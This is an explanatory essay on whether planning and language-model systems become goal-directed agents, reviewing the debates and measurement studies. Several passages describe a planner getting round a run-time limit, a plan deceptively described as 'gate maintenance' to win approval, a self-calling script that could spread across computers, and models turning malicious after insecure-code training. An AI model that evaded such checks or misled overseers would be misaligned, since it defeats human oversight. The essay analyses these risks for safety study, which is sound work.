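Suppose the council's planner finds two ways to keep the high street dry all winter. In the staff plan, employees watch the water gauges in shifts and move the sluice gates by hand, which works with probability 0.6. In the running plan, the council connects the planner to the gauges and gates and leaves it running day and night, which works with probability 0.8. If the search ranks plans by their probability of success, it returns the running plan.

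Nothing in the search favors plans that keep the planner in use. If the next town has a flood-control system that would succeed with probability 0.85, the search returns a plan to borrow that system instead. If the council asks for the cheapest way to get rid of the planner, the search will probably return a plan to switch it off.

If the council still doesn't want software in charge of its gates, it might ban any program from running for more than 24 hours. That would rule out the plan that keeps a program running, but the search might then find a plan with a 0.78 chance of success in which an employee restarts the planner every morning and loads the previous day's log. Every run would obey the rule, and the log would carry the work over from one day to the next.

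A similar problem came up in a 2021 written debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Ngo suggested training agents in settings where a long attention span brings no benefit. Yudkowsky replied that a limit on attention can fail if anything inside the window carries information about earlier events. He also recalled a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Limiting the task is more effective than limiting the program, because if the council asks only about tonight, there may be just one gate setting to choose, and leaving the planner on adds almost nothing.

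Now suppose the council drops the time limit and adds a penalty for side effects. The score becomes the chance of success minus $w$ times the damage elsewhere, with damage on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Chance of success | Damage elsewhere | Score when $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff move the gates | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Planner runs the gates | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Planner runs the gates but spares the farmland | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

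The search finds the third plan, which beats the staff plan at every value of $w$. If it had found only the first two plans, any $w$ above 0.8 would have put the staff back in charge. With the third plan, the penalty saves the farmland, but the planner still runs all winter because nobody counted that as damage. The council could add running all winter to the list of damage, but would then have to decide how bad it is.

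The council could also keep a veto. If the planner scores each plan on the assumption that people will carry it out, the veto comes after the search and doesn't affect the ranking. The council reads the top-ranked plan and, if it refuses that plan, moves on to the next. The veto works as well as the council understands the plans.

The planner could instead predict whether the council will veto a plan, and score the plan by what will happen once the council has read it. A plan that the council refuses achieves nothing, so the score would be the plan's chance of success if accepted multiplied by its chance of acceptance. The search would then choose the wording as well as the plan, because wording can affect acceptance.

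| Plan and description | Chance of success if adopted | Chance of acceptance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff plan, described accurately | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Running plan, described accurately | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Running plan, described as "gate maintenance" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Drexler's remedy for manipulative advice was to score each plan by its results assuming the client accepts it. This removes the reward for the false description, but it also gives both descriptions of the running plan the same score of 0.8, so something else has to choose between them.

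### Searching for a good summary

Choosing that "something else" is most of the problem, according to Armstrong's earlier essay, *Tools versus agents* (2012). An efficient plan for a large goal will list steps such as funding a particular laboratory, emailing a particular politician and typing particular commands, without stating an aim such as taking over the world, so people have to rely on the planner's summary. If the planner scores summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good, one of Armstrong's high-scoring plans turns the tool into an agent that rewires human minds to agree, while the summary promises everyone a cure and other benefits.

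Scoring summaries by their accuracy can also go wrong. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and close, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. People also can't simply compare summaries and pick the best, because they don't know what the summaries describe. Armstrong thought training on toy problems and spot checks would help a little.

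In the same essay, Armstrong writes, "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will". A plan scores badly if people abandon it halfway. A plan to kill everyone one at a time would fail, for example, because people would stop following it after the first few deaths. A search that takes this into account favours plans that people won't want to stop or can't stop in time. Most plans also go better when the planner supervises them, so high-scoring plans bring people back for more advice.

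A commenter replied that predicting approval also helps, because people would reject "kill all humans", making it a useless plan. The veto table shows both effects. Predicting the council's reaction halves the running plan's score when the description is accurate, but it also rewards the false description. Both effects depend on a score that includes people's reactions to the output. Karnofsky's loop has no such score, but it can still recommend the running plan.

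### Veedrac's paperclip script

A system can also produce high-scoring plans without an explicit loop. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) imagines a very good language model that has no goals of its own and keeps no memory between calls. Each call is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model responds with a short script that would prompt it for a list of ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each idea, and run whatever code came back.

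In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac also describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed, or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one call to the model might have produced code to coordinate the other calls, and the programs might have rewritten themselves and spread across the local computers until one branch shut down the rest. The result would be an agent built out of calls to a model that is no smarter than before.

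The script does nothing unless somebody runs it, and the user would have to repair it first. The model guessed the name of the command for calling itself, and a misspelled variable in the printed script would leave the idea out of the request for code. But writing the script required only the knowledge that a program can call a language model and that this might be a good way to get paperclips, not a plan to escape.

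In 2022 it was natural to imagine a person reading the script and deciding what to do. A scaffold that automatically runs the model's commands removes that step. If the scaffold also returns the error messages, the model can fix its own mistakes.

Veedrac also imagines forbidding the model to call itself. The model then recommends calling a different model, much as the council's planner would recommend the next town's system. This is evidence that the model has no wish to be run, but it also means the ban achieves little. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and that agents are just an effective way to do them.

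A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum's copy of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* called this a high-level intuition phrased as an argument. The commenter also rejected the idea that how agentic a system is has nothing to do with how powerfully it optimises. The first complaint seems fair. The story assumes a model with better intuition than anyone who has ever lived, and doesn't show how often a model trained on text would give the most effective plan instead of a plausible one. The model in the story also writes answers as a helpful assistant would, so it isn't a predictor in the narrow sense used here. A system that could only return the probability of a delivery arriving tomorrow couldn't output a script.

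### Which tasks lead to dangerous plans?

Raemon's essay retells a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, who makes a broader claim than Armstrong. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, Wentworth expects that most of the workable plans would involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that people would hate. The list itself would then be dangerous, even before an agent chose a plan from it.

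Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument keeps the same structure, but its conclusion is then false. Ngo was willing to suppose that the argument works for taking over the galaxy, and asked why it would also work for curing cancer. He guessed that it fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as it does for chess.

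Several people in the same discussion explained the chess case by noting that a chess program chooses only among legal moves, and drugging the opponent isn't one of them. The council could likewise let its planner search only over gate settings, so that the running plan would never appear, however well it might have scored. This is a stronger safeguard than the time limit, the penalty or the veto, which all leave the running plan or something like it possible. But it also rules out every plan the council hadn't thought of, such as digging a pond upstream, and finding those plans was the reason for using a planner.

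### Instructions that end and plans that stay on the screen

In the comments on *Tools want to become agents*, one reader proposed giving tools finite instructions. The reader argued that a system told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent that makes paperclips forever, because that would disobey "and stop". Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop ends the search, but not the effects of the plan. The system could suggest creating an agent, then stop as instructed.

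The reader pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give a route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another commenter replied that Google had narrowed the question by hand to roads, ordinary cars and traffic laws, and that narrowing it safely is the hard part. Finite instructions help if the score penalizes leaving anything running afterwards. If the score is only the probability that a million paperclips exist, a plan that leaves a program behind to recount them may still score slightly higher than one that doesn't.

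Leaving the plan on the screen is a better safeguard than it may sound, and in Veedrac's story it was enough. In the 2021 debate, Ngo described a planner that is given a situation and a goal and outputs a plan, whether or not the situation is real. Scott Alexander's commentary, *Practically a Book Review*, explains that for such a system, defeating Voldemort in the Harry Potter books would be little different from ending world hunger. Yudkowsky agreed that this planner might be somewhat safer, but thought that giving it the real world as its situation would make it dangerous even if nothing inside it changed.

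The screen then protects people only to the extent that they can judge what it shows. The council can easily refuse a plan that includes the step "leave the planner connected to the gates". Yudkowsky gives the harder example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer. People can't check for themselves that the protein will fold as promised.

### Ulterior motives and unstated goals

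When a planner recommends running itself, people may suspect an ulterior motive. A planner has one if it would accept a worse plan for the stated goal in order to get something else. If the next town's system were rated 0.85 and the planner 0.8, such a planner might still recommend itself, or report a false figure for the other system. A planner without an ulterior motive might also recommend itself because it is biased. For example, its search might find software solutions before staff rotas, or it might overestimate how well programs work. Better estimates or a wider search would fix that bias.

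Working around a rule does not show that a planner has a motive. The council's planner had none, and it still got around the 24-hour limit with morning restarts. Better evidence would be a planner repeatedly recommending plans that gave it more control, even though it had scored them as worse for the council.

Some critics of tool AI say that a tool without a stated goal has an unstated one. They argue that any process that picks a few outputs from a huge number of possibilities has a goal, and that not writing it down leaves it to chance. This seems right about planners, since the search gives the farmland a weight of zero if the council never mentions it. It is less convincing about a predictor, which can pick its outputs by how well they fit the evidence rather than by what they cause.

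A commenter on the paper by Bengio and colleagues made a similar distinction. An agent's outputs have to depend on how people will respond to them, while a truthful system's outputs don't, leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions. The council could test its planner for this by announcing that it will do the opposite of whichever plan ranks first. If the planner scores plans by what would happen if people carried them out, the running plan will still rank first. If it scores them by what will happen after the council reads the page, it should recommend whichever plan has the best opposite.

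## When a goal is given to a language model in a prompt

The council's planner needed a score and a list of candidate plans, but a language model can take a goal from a single sentence. If a developer types "You run the town's flood defences; keep the streets dry" above the latest gauge readings, the model will probably reply with sensible instructions for the gates.

### Why predicting people produces goal-directed text

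A language model calculates $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. A program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in a vast collection of mostly human text. They don't reward the model in this phase for achieving a goal such as keeping streets dry.

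People write for reasons. An engineer on flood duty who writes "opening the upper gate" in the log is trying to keep water out of the town, and a model can't predict the log well unless it captures how the entries serve that aim. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a base model (a model with only pre-training) helped to write. Linda asks David for a reference, but David secretly wants the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm one. Predicting the lukewarm reference requires some idea of what David wants.

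It also helps to know who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as values and style, and points out that inferring the persona makes the speaker's text easier to predict. If $c$ stands for the kind of writer, a good predictor's output should match

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{text} \mid c, \text{prompt})$$

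Suppose a page about rising water comes from a duty engineer with probability 0.3 and from a novelist with probability 0.7. The engineer opens the gate in the next line with probability 0.9, and the novelist's hero does so with probability 0.2. The predictor should then give "opens the gate" a probability of 0.41. If the page begins with a job description and the instruction to keep the streets dry, the writer is almost certainly an engineer, say with probability 0.95, and the figure rises to about 0.87. The stated goal has made text that serves the goal more likely. (The network doesn't have to calculate the sum in this way.)

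The same reasoning explains why early models responded strangely to small changes of wording. In *janus simulators* (2023), Scott Alexander retells a story about a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and got a smart one. The answers differed because the model was completing a different kind of text each time.

### Simulators and role play

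In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to a law of physics. The same law governs a falling rock and a person climbing a hill, and the person's goal of reaching the top is not a goal of the law. Likewise, the same network can continue a smuggler's plan and a customs officer's report. janus called the network a simulator and the things in its text simulacra. The simulator extends a text one token at a time, and the claim doesn't require the network to contain a copy of the physical world.

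janus argued that a language model is distinct from the agents it simulates, unlike a program trained to win at a game, where it is natural to treat the network and the agent as the same thing. A story the model writes can contain several agents, and they can all vanish when the scene changes. The model will write an ambitious villain's downfall as readily as the villain's success, because villains in stories often fail. janus generalised this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence up to its own.

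Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) reached a similar view of chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A developer puts a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's words, and the model continues the script in character. They thought the model was more like an improvising performer than an actor who has studied a part, because it starts with a range of possible characters and each new line rules some of them out.

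In a game of twenty questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, and finally asks what the object was. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which shows that it had not chosen an object at the start. A developer can easily change this by letting the model write the object down in a hidden monologue. A goal works in much the same way, because once the text contains a plan, later text has to fit it.

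Shanahan and colleagues held that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, even though a character can convincingly appear to. But they added that if the character can send emails, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". That seems right about the whole system, because opening the same gates will have the same effect on flooding in the high street whether the order came from an agent or a convincing imitation of one. The distinction matters more for predicting what the system will do when the prompt changes.

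The simulator view can mislead in one respect, because human-like characters are only weak evidence that the model itself works like a human. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model predicting that text from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. A very strong predictor might therefore contain methods that none of its characters could use, though having such methods doesn't give it a goal.

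### From many characters to one assistant

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. Developers now follow pre-training with post-training, which adjusts the model to answer as a particular assistant. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one of the simulated characters rather than replacing them with something new. They call this character the Assistant, and say that users mostly interact with it.

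*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the Assistant then showed the characters' traits. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant's traits, so this is what we would expect if the model represents the Assistant partly as it represents people in stories.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, to compare the Assistant with four characters that the model played in conversation and with characters in stories it wrote. Only the played characters kept a substantial part of the features associated with the Assistant. So when a user asks a post-trained model to play a pirate, its internal activity is more like that of the Assistant playing a pirate than that of a pirate in a novel. If this holds for other models, the characters are less interchangeable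 than the original simulator view suggests.

Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that seems unlike any person's, such as a model that confirms in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then answers that this is incorrect, then apologises. They suggest that the model is simulating the Assistant badly. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and odd behaviour is explained as poor simulation. They are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of agency. They consider that the model might be like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, or like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

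### Predicting and acting

Post-training makes language models worse at predicting text, at least in older models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. On nine collections of text, the reward-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token. They were worse even on chat transcripts, and remained worse after further training on the same kind of text.

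The reward-trained models predicted their own writing much better than the base models did. When they continued their own text, they gave the likeliest next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. In 100 responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 on average. Li and colleagues thought this repetition served as an outline, and that any agent may need something similar. For example, opening the upper gate now is a good idea only if the system can count on itself to close it later.

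The trade-off, which they suggested might be fundamental, depends on what the model has to predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reviews a line of work in which learning to predict the next observation makes language agents better at reasoning and choosing actions. An agent benefits more from predicting what will happen after it opens a gate than from predicting how a stranger would finish a sentence about gates. The second ability is the one that declined in 2024.

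### Measuring goal-directedness

To measure how much a goal shapes a model's behaviour, researchers pick a candidate goal, work out how a system pursuing it would behave, and compare that with what the model does. A fluent plan for keeping the streets dry doesn't show how much that goal shapes what the model does. Researchers also need to allow for ability, because a system may pursue a goal as well as it can and still fail.

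MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, shows how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

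Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, meaning its probabilities of choosing each action in each situation. $D$ runs over its decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each one, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains a model of behaviour for every achievable level of success. Each model is the most random policy that achieves its level, so it reflects no assumptions about the system beyond how well it does.

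Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single choice like this, the models in $\Pi_U$ go towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues cheese. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which gives exactly 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

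| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |

The mouse in the last row scores the same as the one in the second because it avoids cheese just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score.

MEG measures the evidence that a system is directed towards a goal, so easy goals produce low scores. In one experiment, enlarging the target area in a small grid lowered the score of a perfect policy for reaching it, because more of the possible policies would have reached it anyway. The score also depends on what the researcher measures. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation counts as perfectly directed towards its own outputs, so applying MEG to a language model's text would tell us very little. For the flood defences, the researcher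 would measure the water in the street.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few outcomes. They tested the measure in toy environments.

MEG doesn't separate effort from skill, so a mouse with a blocked nose might go after the cheese as persistently as any other mouse and still score close to zero.

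### Do models use their full ability?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for skill by testing it separately. Their measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $r$ is the system's average result, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the best average result possible with the same abilities. A score of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well.

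In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. With four blocks to choose from, someone who knew all the heights would average 17 cm. Suppose a model measures the blocks accurately enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. It has gained 1.2 cm over random choice when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

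The model learns the blocks' heights by requesting measurements, and it can request any number of them. The error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block, and averaging four measurements would halve that. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model can measure by asking it for the height of a single block and recording the error. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

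In a second task, the model was given the blocks' heights and had to plan two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third task, it also had to build them, while the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined all the others. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

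No model scored a clear 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could have been chance. Models usually failed by taking too few measurements, and all eight took fewer per block when measuring heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead with poor towers instead.

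Long prompts can make models worse at everything, which might have explained why the Gemini models fell short of their ability. Everitt and colleagues checked by leading the models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better that way, so length wasn't the main problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its ability.

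The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness depends on the model and not just the prompt. But the test measures only how well they pursue the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that skips measurements could be pursuing that goal very well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such a model is pursuing the prompt's goal weakly or compromising between the two goals.

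All eight models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

### A model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to full of walls.

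The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Adding walls had a larger effect, lowering the figure from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. Arghal and colleagues then changed each maze without making it harder, by reflecting it, rotating it, transposing it or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favoring certain directions, such as down and right.

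Some mazes also nested one goal inside another, because a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. Other mazes still had a key, but it was useless.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
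| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The first two rows are good evidence of goal-directedness, because the model always fetched the key when it needed it and usually left it alone when it didn't. But even a useless key influenced its moves. In the mazes without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key, and it favoured the route with the key when both routes were equally good. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since keys in games usually help the player. If so, what the model learned in training sometimes interfered with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

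To see what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the maze with up to 75.7% of the squares correct. It identified walls poorly, but its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. After the model had reasoned about its move, the maze was harder to reconstruct, but a second probe identified the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing.

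The reconstructed map could explain some of the mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model may have been moving sensibly towards a slightly wrong location for the goal. But overall, the moves fitted the real maze better (about 87% were optimal) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). They fitted the reconstructed map better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, though this also makes any move more likely to count as right.

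A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. Altering the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, didn't change the model's choices. Only altering all the layers at once had an effect. So the network contains a rough map and some trace of a plan, but these experiments don't establish that they produce the moves.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

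Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse heads for a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three predict the same moves. Similarly, a tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. On their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a researcher's formal model fits the system, and the researcher chose how to describe the goal.

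They also describe cases in which the measures seem to fail. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse seeking the black hole behaves just like one wandering about. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

The black hole seems the least troubling of these. The mouse's MEG is zero, which is right because its behaviour is no evidence either way. MacDermott and colleagues had already described their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A measurement can also depend on a description and still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but two people on the platform will agree about it. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the utility function and the environment will calculate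 the same MEG.

The best reply to the problem of description is to run another experiment. Replacing the cheese with bread would show whether a mouse is after cheese in particular or is just hungry. In the maze, "reach the goal" and "collect the key, then reach the goal" predicted the same moves as long as the key opened a door. Removing the door made the key useless, so the two descriptions then predicted different moves.

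Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite number of experiments can rule out every rival description. This is a serious limit for safety, because the description that matters may differ from the intended goal only in situations nobody has tested. Looking inside the network may help, but they point out that a probe has the same problem, since someone has to decide which examples of goal-directed systems to train it on.

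### Does the goal end with the prompt?

When a prompt gives a base model a goal, the goal is in the text, and the model's weights don't change. If the developer replaces "keep the streets dry" with a recipe, the model no longer writes as a flood engineer. The goal can outlast one run if a scaffold saves notes and feeds them back to the model, but the goal is then stored in the notes.

The goal's influence can also weaken while the prompt is still there. Shanahan and colleagues observed that a conversation gradually extends or overwrites the character the developer described. The block and maze experiments provide little evidence about this, because most runs lasted at most about a hundred steps. Claude's 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that a stated goal can now guide a model's work for much longer, although a proof checker kept showing Claude what was still missing.

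Post-training gives a language model a default character, the Assistant, that doesn't depend on the prompt. This character persists from one conversation to the next, but a long conversation can weaken it. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to jester, and recorded the internal activity that went with each. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant sat at one end of a main direction of variation in this activity, near helpful professionals, and that the direction already existed before post-training. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's end, and its behaviour became less like the Assistant's.

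*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how five models and 175 people behaved when nobody assigned them a goal and they could choose which of six potions to learn to brew. The people explored gradually, each in their own way. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. Separate runs of the same model were very alike, and prompting the model to act like the human participants made only a limited difference. These tendencies evidently come more from training than from the prompt, though a habit of repeating what worked is much less than a goal.

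Further training can change the character in every context. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. The model then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Their explanation is that someone who puts security holes in other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like such a person.

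A small change to the prompts prevented this. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned from the same examples without becoming malicious elsewhere. A prompt used during training can therefore have lasting effects, because it affects what the model learns from the answer.

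## Whether pursuing an imposed goal amounts to having it

Nobody asked for the model trained on insecure code to be malicious, so its malice can hardly count as its developers' goal. The flood defences seem a simpler case. The council wants dry streets, and the system works towards them because someone told it to or rewarded it for doing so. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has that goal itself or only serves the council's.

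### Whose goal is it?

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the goal still belongs to the people who set it. Popa's example is mental health monitoring software that overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous, and advises the user accordingly. Its internal workings alone don't explain this caution, which makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The software may set itself subgoals, but they serve the designers' goal. Popa accepts that such a system can have "minimal agency", which requires only that something distinct from its surroundings acts by itself in line with a goal or norm. Pursuing one's own goals is a more advanced form of agency, such as that of human adults. Noller, in *Extended human agency*, takes the related view that AI extends people's agency.

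Popa's main concern is responsibility. If a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures a child, Popa looks at what the designers built it for and which other norms, such as safety, they should have respected. That seems a sensible way to assign blame but is less useful for prediction. Suppose the mental-health software has learned to do whatever keeps people opening the app, because the most frequent users in its training data recovered. Popa could fairly call this a failure to serve the designers' goal, but predicting what the software will do next requires knowing what it has learned to pursue.

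Functional accounts start from how a system works, or how it came to work that way. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a system goals, unlike supervised learning, which trains a system on correct answers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it encounters next, and it receives a reward instead of the correct answer.

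Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing, while opening a door with it scores 100 and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, and each update corrects the whole error. On the first successful attempt, the estimate for opening the door rises to 100, but the estimate for picking up the key stays at zero. On the second attempt, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the error for picking up the key is $0 + 0.9 \times 100 - 0 = 90$. The key is now worth 90, entirely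 because of the door. For Butlin, an agent is a system that has learned to act for the sake of later results in this way, whoever chose the reward. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems which search forward with a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* doesn't make agency depend on where a goal comes from. In Dung's minimal sense, a system is goal-directed if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains it despite disturbances, so that attributing the goal helps people predict what the system does. Goal-directedness is one of five dimensions of agency. Autonomy is the ability to act without being prompted and to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person in between, and planning is how far ahead a system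 can coordinate its decisions. Intentionality, the dimension closest to having a goal in the way a person does, is acting for reasons. Dung suggests that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

For Popa, the goal of dry streets belongs to people in all of the following cases. Butlin and Dung would distinguish between them.

| System | On Butlin's account | On Dung's account |
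|---|---|---|
| A controller trained by reward to keep the streets dry | An agent with a goal, if it learned to act for later results | Goal-directed, with some capacity for planning |
| A network trained only to copy that controller's actions | Not an agent | As goal-directed as the original, if it behaves the same way |
| A base model told in a prompt to keep the streets dry | Not an agent, because its outputs in training never affected its later inputs | Goal-directed as far as a goal helps to predict it, but low in autonomy because it waits for a prompt |

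The copy is a hard case for Butlin, who thinks agency depends on history and so accepts that an agent and a non-agent can behave identically. If the copy matched the original in every situation, knowing that only one of them was an agent would not help the council. Their histories are still useful evidence of how they would behave in untested situations. The original learned partly from its own mistakes, while the copy saw only what a competent controller does, so they may behave differently when something goes wrong.

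Other functional accounts also allow imposed goals. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), which covers natural and artificial systems, defines agency as the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) classify systems by their functions and accept that people set most of the systems' goals. This approach seems better for predicting what a system will do. A system can have a goal in Dung's minimal sense even if the goal is also someone else's.

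### The argument from coherence

According to another argument, a capable enough system will act as though it maximises expected utility, as in the textbook definition of an agent, because otherwise it will waste things it wants. If this is right, the system's history is unimportant.

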